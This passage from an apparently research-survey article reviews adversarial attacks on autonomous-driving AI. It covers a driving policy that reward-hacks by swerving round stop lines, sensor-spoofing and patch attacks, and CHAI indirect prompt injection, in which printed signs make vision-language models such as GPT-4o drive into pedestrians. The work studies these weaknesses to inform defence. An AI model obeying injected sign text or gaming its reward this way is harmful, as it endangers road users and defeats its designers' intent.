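Red-light violations were frequent. Of 110 such violations by one of the networks, about 84 percent occurred because the two simulators applied different rules. The training simulator did not penalise a car that had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red, but CARLA did if the car had not fully entered the junction. In the other 16 percent, the car pulled into the oncoming lane and drove round the stop line. This avoided the penalty in training because the simulator drew the line only across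 the lane entering the junction. Engineers call this reward hacking, because the policy earned its reward in a way its designers had not intended.

Unlike the ring exploit, this behaviour showed up in ordinary testing, without anyone luring the car into the oncoming lane. It had an obvious cause that a better penalty could remove. Gigaflow's policy rarely ran red lights, although Sisask and colleagues believe its simulator handled them in much the same way.

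Their findings about cooperation are more relevant to an attacker. They staged 63 encounters at junctions and roundabouts between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line, without a collision. But the car on the main road gave way in 59 percent of them, although it had priority, and hiding the stop lines changed the outcome of only one encounter. The cars apparently ignored the stop lines and avoided each other by negotiating, which works as long as the other driver negotiates too.

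In the training data, each car had its own penalty for collisions, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Cars with a penalty below 0.1 had little reason to avoid a crash. By chance, about a fifth of all pairs should include such a car, but these pairs accounted for 49 percent of collisions. The other car's penalty made little difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that one driver can do only so much to prevent a collision.

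More self-play does not necessarily remove a policy's remaining failures. *CounterPlay* found that a policy with 100 billion steps of experience kept repeating the same mistakes, mostly timeouts, in which the car kept giving way or got stuck in a deadlock until its time ran out. Retrying from the same late moment often failed again, but driving more assertively from an earlier point could solve the problem. A training method based on this finding fixed a substantial share of the timeouts with only 1 percent more experience. A learned policy can evidently also be too timid, and another driver might be able to keep it waiting on purpose.

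### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published the direct counterpart of the KataGo attack, which would freeze a driving policy as strong as Gigaflow's and train an adversary to beat it. *CounterPlay* lists the nearest work. ADV-0 and AWM adapt a planner to traffic that is trained to expose its failures, while the BehaviorBench test puts planners among eight fixed kinds of traffic, from simple rule-following cars to replayed recordings. Fixed traffic cannot learn a particular planner's weaknesses. The strongest self-play policies therefore have impressive results in ordinary traffic but almost no public evidence about their worst case, which is an important gap given what happened to KataGo.

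Cost is unlikely to be the reason. Gigaflow simulates a million kilometres for less than $5, so its whole training run came to under $8,000. The ring attack needed 14 percent of the computation used to train its target, and an adversary that used the same share of Gigaflow's driving would cost about $1,100. It is harder to choose a reward that excludes unavoidable crashes. The reward could use the motorway study's blame rules, or regret measured against a competent driver.

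### Where the simulator differs from the street

The simulator itself causes some of the failures seen in simulation. In the Tartu study, a timing mismatch caused most of the red-light violations. When Gigaflow was tested on CARLA, a third of the recorded faults came from gridlock among CARLA's own cars and about a sixth from imprecise checks at stop signs and red lights. An adversary rewarded for failures could learn to produce these, much as the first Go adversary exploited a scoring rule. Researchers have to watch the recordings to tell such failures apart from real weaknesses.

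Gigaflow, the motorway study and PlanFuzz all skip perception, so they cannot show whether a car would correctly detect the hostile driver or the cardboard box. None of these experiments tested the software in a robotaxi or a car on sale, and a company's planner may include checks that research models lack. The simulated failure rates are therefore not estimates of how often such an attack would work on a real road.

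The simulator can also give the attacker knowledge that nobody on a real street would have. In the UniAD and VAD tests, the platform chose the hostile car's path only after recording the victim's exact route through an identical scene.

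## Laboratory attacks on what the car perceives

In most of the simulated traffic experiments, the victim received the exact position of every other road user. A real car must work out those positions from its cameras, lidar and radar. An attacker can interfere with that step by changing how an object near the road looks, sending false signals to a sensor, or tampering with the sensor itself. Researchers usually measure such attacks by how often a detector is wrong. Few have checked whether the errors would change what the car does.

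### Patterns that work from many viewpoints

A camera on a moving car sees a road sign at many sizes and angles and in changing light. Early attacks optimised a pattern for one fixed image, and a small rotation or change of distance often undid them. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, addressed this with a method called expectation over transformation, which searches for a pattern that works on average over all the conditions in which a camera might see it:

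$$\hat{x}=\arg\max_{x'}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y^*\mid t(x'))\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),t(x))\big]\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the original appearance of the object, $x'$ the altered one and $y^*$ the label the attacker wants. $T$ is the range of viewing conditions, and $t$ is one condition drawn from it, such as a 20-degree turn in dim light. The function $d$ measures how different the two versions look under that condition, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search penalises visible changes.

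Suppose one pattern gives the target label a probability of 99 percent at 5 metres and 1 percent at 15 metres, while another gives it 60 percent at both. The average log probability is about −2.3 for the first pattern and −0.5 for the second, so the search selects the second, which works moderately well at both distances. The patch that made a classifier label a banana as a toaster relied on the same averaging, but without the penalty for visible changes.

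Athalye and colleagues tested the method on a 3D-printed turtle, with white-box access to a classifier of everyday objects. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier labelled the turtle a rifle 82 times, gave another wrong answer 16 times and was right twice. Attacks that had to work under a wider range of conditions generally needed more visible changes.

### The stop-sign stickers and the sceptics

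Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied a similar principle to road signs. They averaged over real photographs of signs and computer-generated variations, and confined the changes to black and white stickers that looked like graffiti. They had white-box access to the sign classifier, which they had built themselves. In photographs taken from 1.5 to 12 metres away, the classifier read a stickered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit every time. In video from a phone mounted in a car approaching at up to 20 mph, it did so in 84.8 percent of the sampled frames.

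No car was using the classifier, but a car that accepted this answer would drive through the junction. Eykholt and colleagues cropped each picture to the sign by hand before classifying it. With less careful cropping, the share of pictures read as the chosen speed limit fell to 70 percent for this classifier and 60 percent for a second one, although both still gave a wrong answer in at least 90 percent of cases.

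In the same month, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that such attacks would hardly matter to a moving car, because it would misread an altered sign only from a narrow range of distances. They printed small altered stop signs and photographed them from half a metre and from 1.5 metres, to imitate a full-size sign a few metres away. With one kind of alteration, the YOLO detector found 29 percent of the altered signs at the shorter distance, compared with 65 percent of the unaltered ones. At the longer distance the attack had almost no effect, with 27 percent of the altered signs found and 28 percent of the unaltered ones.

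That experiment was weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. At 1.5 metres the detector missed nearly three-quarters of the unaltered signs, so an attack could cause few additional misses. Lu and colleagues also used attacks optimised for a single image, without averaging over distances. Their result is good evidence that an attack which ignores distance fails when the distance changes, but it provides little evidence about attacks designed for a moving camera.

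Their second paper, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), was a stronger challenge to the sticker attack. They ran YOLO and another standard detector, Faster R-CNN, on Eykholt and colleagues' own pictures and videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. A classifier is given a cropped sign, with the stickers always in roughly the same place, but a detector has to find the sign in the whole picture. Its boxes are never exact, so the pattern appears shifted and rescaled, and the surroundings also provide clues. But the stickers were made to fool a different network, so the attack failed partly because it didn't transfer. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown that a physical object could fool a detector.

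By December 2017, two research groups had shown that physical objects could fool object detectors. Lu, Sibai and Fabry, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), made objects that misled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, though the changes had to be large. Eykholt and colleagues replied with *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017). They designed their stickers by averaging over more conditions, including the sign's position in the image, and in their video YOLO detected the sign only when the camera was very close. The stickers also fooled Faster R-CNN in many frames, although they were not designed for it. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), a white-box attack hid a stop sign from YOLO in at least 85 percent of indoor video frames. Another attack in that study made YOLO detect a nonexistent stop sign on a wall or cupboard in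 25 to 79 percent of frames, an error that could make a car brake without cause.

### Why a missed frame may not become a missed stop

A tracker between the detector and the planner predicts where each object should appear in the next image and matches new detections to those predictions. It typically keeps an object on its list for a while after the detector loses it, so a hiding attack has to start working before the tracker registers the object or last until the tracker drops it. An appearing attack usually has to succeed several times in quick succession before the system treats the object as real.

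Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how much attacks on stop signs affect a car's driving. They printed signs altered by three earlier attack methods, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and recorded how often four detectors found them. They fed these detection rates into a simulated car with a tracker, the Apollo planner and standard controls. They tested five pairings of attack and detector, with ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, and the car never crossed the stop line.

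The most successful attack, a reproduction of the sticker method, had an average success rate of 71.2 percent against YOLO. The detection rates at each distance show how misleading that average is:

| Distance to the sign | Unaltered sign detected | Stickered sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–45 m | 0% | 0.1% or less |

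More than half of the average comes from distances at which this detector cannot see any stop sign. By the same calculation, the detector missed the unaltered sign 66.4 percent of the time. The stickers worked best within 5 metres of the sign. By then the tracker had already registered the sign, and at 30 mph the simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop.

The zero may still understate the risk. The simulation dropped detections at random, frame by frame, but a real pattern may hide a sign for many frames in a row, which is harder for a tracker to bridge. Wang, Luo and colleagues also redesigned the attacks around the sizes at which a sign appears to an approaching car and the distance the car needs to brake. This raised the rate of stop-line violations by around 70 percentage points in simulation, so the earlier attacks failed partly because they were optimised for the wrong distances.

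Longer attacks succeed more often. In *RACF* (2026), which tested a small model car moving at 1 to 2 metres a second, an undefended system failed in 50 percent of trials when the attack lasted half a second, 90 percent when it lasted one second, and 100 percent when it lasted three. A car at 50 km/h covers about 42 metres in three seconds, so a roadside pattern would have to work over most of the approach.

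Attackers can also target the tracker. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) presents the first attack on multi-object tracking, called tracker hijacking. The attack briefly shifts the box that the detector draws around a car. The tracker registers the shift as movement, predicts that the car is heading sideways and stops matching it to the car's true position. After an error in as little as one frame, a vehicle ahead can seem to leave the lane, or a parked one can seem to enter it. An attack that only tries to hide objects had to fool the detector in more than 98 percent of frames to affect the tracker.

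Tracking therefore makes simple attacks much harder, but it also gives the attacker a new target. The 2025 review *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* cites a more recent attack in which the way a person moves, without any pattern, makes a tracker confuse two identities. This closely resembles the adversarial policies in the game experiments.

### Patches built on several detectors

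An attacker without access to a car's detector has to build a patch on other detectors and rely on it fooling the car's as well. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) optimised one patch against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together. Their method, AdvAD, keeps adjusting the weight given to each detector so that the patch does not specialise in one of them. A patch that fools two differently built networks is more likely to exploit a weakness that a third network shares.

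The third detector Zhu and colleagues tested was SSD, the only one they had not used to build the AdvAD patch. They scored each detector from 0 to 100 by mean average precision, which combines how many objects it finds with how many of its detections are right. With a plain grey patch on the objects in a set of everyday photographs, SSD scored 56.9. With the AdvAD patch it scored 32.1, and with an earlier patch built on YOLOv5 alone it scored 37.5. When they included SSD among the detectors used to build the patch, its score fell to 21.0. The black-box attack, built without SSD, therefore lowered the score about 70 percent as much as the attack built with it.

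This is good evidence of transfer between published detectors, but weak evidence about cars, because the photographs mostly show everyday scenes and the detectors weren't controlling a vehicle. Zhu and colleagues also put patches on trucks in the CARLA simulator, and tested printed ones on vehicles outdoors and on people indoors. They call the success rates in these real scenes high but give no figures, distances or speeds. The danger would be a car that fails to brake for a truck or pedestrian. Only tests on cars on sale can show whether patches transfer to their closed software.

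### Posters that look like vehicles to a detector

An attacker normally has to attach something to a truck to hide it, but laying a poster on the road may be enough to make a car detect a truck that isn't there. In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, Wang, He and colleagues used a method called AdvRoad to design car-sized posters that look like road surface to people but make a camera-based 3D detector report a vehicle. Such a detector estimates an object's position in space as well as in the image.

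With white-box access, researchers digitally added the posters to recorded traffic scenes, 7 to 10 metres ahead of or behind the car. Six detectors reported a vehicle within two metres of the poster in 37 to 63 percent of attempts, compared with at most 1.5 percent without a poster. An ordinary photograph of a vehicle, laid flat on the road, made the detectors report a phantom vehicle in 6 to 45 percent of attempts, so part of the weakness does not depend on optimised images.

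The highest success rates depend on tailoring the poster to the scene. Wang, He and colleagues tested this on only one detector, where success fell from 62.6 to 23.4 percent without tailoring. An attacker could photograph the place beforehand but could not know the exact light and traffic when a car arrives.

In physical tests, Wang, He and colleagues trained a detector for their own camera and laid out a printed poster. The detector reported a phantom in 49.4 percent of attempts in sunlight, 28.3 percent in shade and 19.5 percent indoors. They do not report the camera's speed, which matters a lot because a faster car captures fewer images of the poster. At 50 km/h, a car travels from 10 to 7 metres from the poster in about 0.2 seconds, enough for about four images at 20 a second. If the detector saw the phantom in half of the images, independently each time, and the tracker required three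 detections in a row, the tracker would register the phantom about 19 percent of the time. At 20 km/h the car would take about 11 images there, so the attack is more plausible in slow traffic, where sudden braking does less harm.

An older poster by some of the same researchers worked better, succeeding up to 91 percent of the time, but it was conspicuous. After the detectors were briefly retrained on that poster, it almost never worked. The road-coloured posters still succeeded about 20 percent of the time after the same kind of retraining, because the method can produce many different ones.

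### Stripes that upset depth estimates

Some driving systems estimate distance with two cameras placed side by side. The software finds each point of the left image in the right image and measures how far it has shifted. Close objects shift more than distant ones:

$$Z=\frac{fB}{s}$$

$Z$ is the distance to the object, $B$ the distance between the cameras, $f$ the focal length in pixels, and $s$ the shift in pixels. If $fB$ is 300, a shift of 15 pixels means the object is 20 metres away. On a surface with stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, the software can easily match a stripe to its neighbour. It then measures a shift of 20 or 10 pixels and puts the object at 15 or 30 metres. The shorter estimate could make a car brake for no reason, and the longer one could make it brake too late.

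In September 2026, University of Florida researchers reported that this ambiguity affects both conventional depth software and AI models, across several sensors. They projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the perception system placed part of the vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking (University of Florida, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, 2026). The weakness comes from how stereo matching works, so an attacker may not need to know the particular model. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, pointed out that fences and other regular structures can cause the same error without an attacker. The university's announcement does not include the attack's success rate, or the distance or speed at which it worked.

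Earlier work gives some idea of how well such patterns work outside a computer. Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, found that simple repeated textures worked well digitally but poorly once printed, and that a different arrangement worked much better. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) tested a black-box patch on a vehicle with industrial stereo cameras. Even in low light, the patch produced an error score above 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, while patches optimised pixel by pixel scored close to zero. Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026), in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale*, used a textured object whose estimated depth blends into the background. This is the more dangerous kind of error, because a car would have no reason to brake for an obstacle that seems to be part of the background.

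### False echoes

An attacker can make a lidar sensor detect points where there is no object by sending light to it at the right moment, or remove points from a real object by disrupting its echoes. False points ahead of the car can cause an emergency stop, and missing points can cause the car to hit the object. These attacks don't require access to the car's software, but the attacker has to keep signals aimed at a moving sensor.

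*ATLAS* (2026) is a benchmark built from recordings of 195 drives by Waymo vehicles. It simulates phantoms that stay in one place, as when a roadside attacker imitates a parked car, and phantoms that keep pace with the victim, as when the attacker drives alongside. It also varies when an attack starts and how it builds up over time, since many detectors combine several lidar scans. *ATLAS* therefore models an attack on the road better than a single altered scan does, although its attacks are digital and no car responds to them.

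Some newer lidar units recognise their own pulses and reject foreign ones, which makes false signals much harder to inject. A mirror gets round this protection because the light it returns is the sensor's own. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used mirrors to create a phantom vehicle that made the planner stop hard, risking a rear-end collision. *MirrorDrift* (2026) targeted the car's estimate of its own position. The researchers mounted a lidar unit with pulse recognition on an electric wheelchair, and a mirror beside the route still distorted the path the software calculated. A car that misjudged its position could leave its lane, but the wheelchair moved far more slowly and scanned the mirror for much longer than a car on a main road would.

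Radar compares the signal it sends with the signal that returns. If an attacker returns an altered copy, the radar can register an object at the wrong distance or speed, which could make the car brake needlessly or too late. The 2025 review of sensor attacks cites mmSpoof, a 2023 study that spoofs car radar by reflecting its signal, and a proposed defence in which the radar hops randomly between frequencies. There is much less published evidence on radar than on cameras or lidar, and too little to say how often such attacks would succeed at traffic speeds.

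### Interference, tape and scratches

An attacker can also spoil a camera's picture after the light has entered the lens. The camera sends each picture to the computer in rows, and electromagnetic signals injected into the camera's circuits can destroy some of the rows on the way. The computer then misreads the colours, and coloured strips appear across the picture. The attacker doesn't need to know the detection model but has to get a small transmitter close to the camera.

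Liao, Yan and colleagues, in *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, simulated this damage on 10,000 traffic photographs. On undamaged pictures, three driving models had detection scores between 0.74 and 0.84 out of 1. With severe interference, the scores fell to between 0.21 and 0.38, with the lowest on highways. The models' ability to mark the drivable part of the road declined much less. A car that missed the vehicle ahead might therefore still treat the lane as clear and fail to stop.

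Liao and colleagues also compared the simulated damage with real interference on 100 other pictures. They found no statistically significant difference in how the two affected about a dozen detectors. The scores fell in a similar pattern, but with so few detectors this does not prove that the two are equivalent. The tests used still pictures, so they cannot show whether a tracker would keep following an object through the damaged frames.

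Tampering with the sensor needs even closer access, because the attacker has to touch the car. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes research from Munich, presented in August 2026, in which tape over a lidar unit or camera shifts the sensor's perspective. Both sensors sit on the outside of the car, and Laskov doubts that owners check them for tape. He gives no success rates or speeds. An object that appears in the wrong place could make a car brake needlessly, steer wrongly or fail to stop.

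An attacker who tampers with a parked car's camera once could affect every later journey. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) used this idea against image classifiers, with a dotted sticker on the lens that was hard to notice. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) found that small scratches on a lens can shift depth estimates under bright light, and that adding a second camera does not prevent this. Robotaxis may be less exposed than private cars if staff clean and inspect them regularly.

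### When two sensors have to agree

A poster on the road has no height, so lidar would measure a flat surface where the camera detects a van. A system that compares the two could reject the phantom van. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) found that attacks on the camera alone had limited effect on cars with several kinds of sensor, and identified lidar as the component that most needs protection. However, lidar measures shape and distance, so it cannot check the number on a speed-limit sign, and a car that relies on cameras alone cannot make this comparison.

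Combining sensors also hinders lidar attacks. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, showed that simple false points that had fooled lidar-only systems did not disrupt systems that combined lidar with a camera. They then found a way around this defense. A box around a car in a camera image shows the car's direction well but its distance poorly, so the box corresponds to a long pyramid of space in front of the lens, called a frustum. False lidar points anywhere in that pyramid are consistent with the image, and an attacker can use them to make a real car seem closer or farther away than it is.

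Hallyburton and colleagues found that all eight perception algorithms they tested, some using lidar alone and some using both sensors, were vulnerable to this frustum attack. When sustained over time, the attack also misled the tracker and led the simulated car to make dangerous decisions. It worked because the data from the two sensors stayed consistent, so a check for disagreement between them would not detect it.

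An attacker may also try to fool the camera and lidar at once. *MirrorGuard* (2026) cites earlier work on solid objects designed to be invisible to both, which is possible because an object's shape affects what each sensor detects. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026), a review of 48 studies, simulated an attack that uses an infrared projection and false lidar points to create the same phantom object in the same place. The review also found that most research covers only short periods and lacks real-world testing. On a real street, the attacker would have to keep both illusions aligned from the viewpoint of a moving car.

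## Attacks on models that drive end to end or read text

In a modular system, a patch's effect has to carry through the tracker and the planner before it can change the car's movements. With an end-to-end model, an attacker who has the weights can calculate how each pixel changes the path, and doesn't need to hide a truck or create a phantom one. Any image that makes the network output a path into the truck is enough. The system may also have no separate list of objects to check the path against.

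Some newer driving models also read text. A vision-language model can understand a handwritten detour sign, which is useful in a car, but it may also follow a sign that an attacker wrote.

### Planners that score a list of paths

Many recent end-to-end planners score a set of possible paths and pass the highest-scoring one to the controller. Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, attacked four such research planners with a white-box method called DERAIL. One, DiffusionDrive, refines 20 typical paths before scoring them. The other three are versions of GTRS, with lists of 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 ready-made paths. In all four, learned parts of the network produce the scores, and nothing checks the chosen path afterwards.

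The scores are often close. Suppose stopping behind a truck scores 5.0 and running into it scores 4.8. An attacker can change the car's choice by lowering the first score and raising the second by a little more than 0.1 each. If a change to the image can move any score by at most $d$, it can close a gap of at most $2d$, so a planner with wide gaps would resist small changes. This inequality only shows which changes are too small to work, although Bouzidi and colleagues present it as proof that a large enough change will succeed. Their experiments provide the evidence that real gaps are small enough to exploit.

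Choosing the highest score is an abrupt step, and most tiny changes to an image leave the choice as it was, so the attacker gets no hint about which direction to search in. DERAIL therefore works on a blend of all the paths:

$$\hat{\tau}=\sum_{v}\frac{e^{\beta \ell_v}}{\sum_j e^{\beta \ell_j}}\;\tau^{(v)}$$

Here $\tau^{(v)}$ is a candidate path, $\ell_v$ is its score, and $\beta$ is a constant. A larger $\beta$ brings the blend closer to the single best-scoring path. The attack changes the image to push this blend far forward without swerving, far to one side, and towards abrupt changes of speed. It does not require the correct path.

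Bouzidi and colleagues used NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded city driving. In one test they changed only the front-camera image, shifting each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In another they digitally pasted a patch onto the nearest vehicle, half as wide and half as high as the vehicle in the image. The table shows the percentage of scenes in which the chosen path led to a collision that was the planner's fault. The patch tests used only scenes with a suitable vehicle nearby, so they have their own baseline.

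| Planner | Original image | Altered pixels | Patch scenes, no patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 13.6 |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3 | 50.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 10.7 |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5 | 45.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 9.1 |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9 | 25.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.9 |

Aiming the attack at the path made a large difference. With the same pixel limit, an attack that only raised DiffusionDrive's training loss brought its collision rate to 9.1 percent, and an attack on its image-processing layers left the rate at 1.0 percent. GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense also use learned scores to predict collisions and departures from the road. These scores may have helped GTRS-Dense, the most resistant of the four models, but they rely on the same image features as the rest of the network, so the attack could corrupt them too.

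The patches worked much less well and hardly affected one planner. Bouzidi and colleagues optimised each patch on the same recorded drive they tested it on, so the results are little evidence of how well a patch would work on a street the attacker has not filmed. They report a 100 percent success rate for the altered pixels, but they count an attack as successful if the planner's overall score falls at all. By that measure, patches of random pixels succeeded in 42 to 55 percent of cases.

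The planner produced one path for each scene, and a simulated controller followed it while the other traffic moved as recorded, so the test was not closed-loop. A real car would plan again a fraction of a second later, which would help if the attack worked only on one image, but not if it kept working as the car approached.

### Altered images that look natural

Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, let the car act on the mistakes their attack caused. The attack generates a complete new image that closely resembles the original. It uses flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into realistic pictures. The attack runs a camera image backwards through such a network to find the noise that would produce it, slightly alters both the noise and the transformation, and generates the image again.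 It repeats this 50 times, looking for the alterations that most disturb the driving model's internal features, with extra weight on the part of the image where the road usually is.

They call the method gray-box because the attacker does not have the planning half of the victim model. But the attacker can compute gradients through the transformer that processes the images, which amounts to white-box access to that half.

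Zeng and colleagues ran the closed-loop test on SimLingo, a research model that is built on a small vision-language model and drives in the CARLA simulator. Without the attack, it completed all ten test routes. When they altered one image in ten, it completed 17 percent of a route on average and often left the road. An older attack that only shifts colours seemed stronger because it cut route completion to zero, but the car never set off. Zeng and colleagues regard a frozen car as much less dangerous than one that leaves the road, which is true if the car is parked but not if it stops in a motorway lane.

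Producing each image took about 6.7 seconds on a powerful graphics card, far too slow to use in a moving car. Zeng and colleagues suggest preparing images in advance or printing the patterns as patches, but they tested neither. For now, the attack works only for someone who can already alter images inside the car's computer.

The attack also depended heavily on access to the target model. Images built against SimLingo misled another model, TransFuser, in 12.8 percent of cases. Images built against TransFuser misled SimLingo in 46.7 percent, slightly below the 50.7 percent for ordinary projected gradient descent. These figures don't support the conclusion by Zeng and colleagues that an attacker needs to know only that the target contains a transformer.

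### Driving models attacked without access

An attacker without a model's weights can develop the attack on a public model instead. *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) presented the first visual attack designed for driving vision-language models, which lowered their test scores by up to 17 percent with white-box access and up to 7.5 percent without it. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) then presented an attack that needs neither the target model's weights nor queries to it.

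The attack uses CLIP, a public network that measures how well a picture matches a caption, as a stand-in for the driving model. A language model starts from a driving mistake, such as accelerating at a red light, and writes a false description of the scene that would justify it. The attack then alters the camera image until CLIP matches it to that description. It also tries to flip CLIP's classification of the scene as safe or unsafe. The attack aims for a consistent false description because a model that answers questions about perception, prediction and planning in turn might recover from a single wrong detail.

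The attack lowered the score of Dolphins, a model trained to answer questions about driving, from 44.9 to 34.7. On the same questions, the score of GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, fell from 47.6 to 33.9. These losses are moderate, and the attack could change each pixel by up to 10 percent of its range, about three times the limit in the DERAIL tests.

The effect was smaller in closed-loop driving. LMDrive, a research model that drives in the CARLA simulator, scored 49.3 without the attack and 40.0 with it, averaged over three runs. It drove poorly even without the attack, completing 59 percent of its routes, compared with 55 percent under attack.

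Wang, Zhang and colleagues also printed patches and stuck them on a stop sign and a second vehicle on an indoor track. Two small robot cars drove on the track, using Dolphins to choose actions and a language model to turn those into wheel commands. The cars finished 13 of 18 runs without the patches and 2 of 18 with them. One car drove past the stop sign, and the other ran into the second vehicle. The difference is large and comes from a real closed-loop test, but the test was small and used toy-sized cars. The study didn't include runs with an ordinary sticker, which would have shown how much of the drop came from the optimised pattern.

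### Signs that a model obeys

An attack on a model that reads text can use plain words instead of patterns that mean nothing to people. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a sign placed in a camera's view could make a vision-language model choose a dangerous action. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker's instruction reaches the model through the material it is processing and not from its user.

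The attacker can query the model and knows the written instructions that the vehicle's software gives it. Burbano and colleagues call this black-box access, but it is gray-box access by the definitions used here. The method has two stages:

1. A second language model proposes short phrases and receives a report on which ones changed the victim's answer. It uses these reports to suggest better phrases, and the result is a list of about ten.
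2. A search program tries combinations of phrase and colour on several images at once, and keeps the combination that works on the most images.

An attacker does not know exactly what the camera will record, so it helps to test a sign on several images at once. When Burbano and colleagues designed signs for single images of a drone landing, the signs succeeded 84 percent of the time on those images but only 48 percent on new ones. A sign designed for many images succeeded 73 percent of the time on those images and 71 percent on new ones.

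Both stages contributed. In the landing test, a poorly chosen phrase in optimised colours worked 6 percent of the time, a well-chosen phrase in plain colours 26 percent, and the full method 73 percent. A person reads the same words whatever their colour, so the effect of colour suggests that the attack, like the patches, partly exploits a quirk of the model's image processing, and not only its tendency to follow text it should ignore.

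For driving, Burbano and colleagues used the questions from DriveLM, a research system that asks a model about six camera views before it chooses an action. They put these questions to GPT-4o and to InternVL, a smaller model with public weights. Neither had any special training in driving. In one scene, pedestrians were crossing in front of the car, and the correct action was to brake. The signs produced the attacker's chosen action in 81.8 percent of attempts with GPT-4o. The results on images that played no part in designing the signs are more informative:

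| Task | Model | Attacker's chosen answer, no sign | With sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | GPT-4o | 2% | 82% |
| Driving | InternVL | 33% | 51% |
| Drone landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 71% |
| Drone landing | InternVL | 22% | 52% |
| Drone tracking | GPT-4o | 0% | 91% |
| Drone tracking | InternVL | 15% | 67% |

InternVL drove poorly even without an attack, giving the attacker's answer in a third of the driving cases with no sign present. GPT-4o drove better but was easier to mislead, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading. If they are right, improving a model's ability to read could make it more vulnerable to misleading signs.

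The best published figure for the tracking task, in which a drone looks for a particular police car, is 95.5 percent, although the main results table gives about 92. For the landing task, The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports 68.1 percent, while the paper gives 72.8. The kind of test matters more than these small differences. The driving test used still images, and no car moved in response. Only the landing task was also tested in closed loop, in a simulated city, where the sign diverted the drone to the wrong roof in 92 percent of runs.

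GPT-4o's written explanations show that it still detected the hazards when the sign was present. In one driving scene, it listed the pedestrians and other vehicles, then gave the traffic signal as its reason for turning left across the crossing. Better pedestrian detection would not have helped, because the model gave the sign more weight than the pedestrians.

Burbano and colleagues then put printed signs in front of a small robotic car blocked by a second one. Without a sign, GPT-4o chose to drive on in 4 percent of photographs from the car's camera. It did so in 88 percent with a sign on the car ahead and in 93 percent with a sign beside it. InternVL chose to drive on in 17, 54 and 42 percent, respectively. The signs also worked in poor light and from different angles. But the scores come from photographs, so they do not show whether a model would have changed its answer as the obstacle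 came closer.

The signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, so an attacker could choose words that most people nearby can't read. Making a car ignore all text would not be a good solution, because it has to obey a road worker holding a stop sign. A human driver decides which signs to obey by looking at who is holding the sign and whether the instruction makes sense, and would not drive into a crowd because a placard said to go ahead.

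### A screen that steers the car behind

A roadside sign or patch can affect a passing car for only a few seconds. Sun and colleagues wanted to control a car for a whole journey, so they put the pattern on a screen at the back of another vehicle. In their attack, JackZebra, this vehicle drives about 12 metres ahead of the victim car and uses a rear-facing camera to change the picture in response to what the victim does. The aim is to bring the victim to a destination the attacker chooses while the car keeps driving normally.

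Before the attack, Sun and colleagues optimise a pattern for each of five steering angles, from 18 degrees left to 18 degrees right. They do this against the worst surroundings they can find:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\max_{\delta_b,\,\delta_s}\;L\big(y^*,\;f(V_\delta+\delta_b,\;S+\delta_s)\big)$$

Here $V_\delta$ is the camera image with pattern $\delta$ on the screen, $S$ stands for other inputs such as the satellite position, and $y^*$ is the path the attacker wants. The inner search changes the background by $\delta_b$ and the other inputs by $\delta_s$, within limits, to make the pattern fail. The outer search improves the pattern so that it works despite these changes. This is stricter than averaging over viewing conditions, which lets a pattern fail badly in a few of them.

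On the road, the attacker's computer estimates how far the victim is from the attacker's route, $l_v$, and how far its heading is off, $\Delta\theta$. It then calculates a steering correction

$$\Delta\phi=-k_l\,l_v-k_\theta\,\Delta\theta$$

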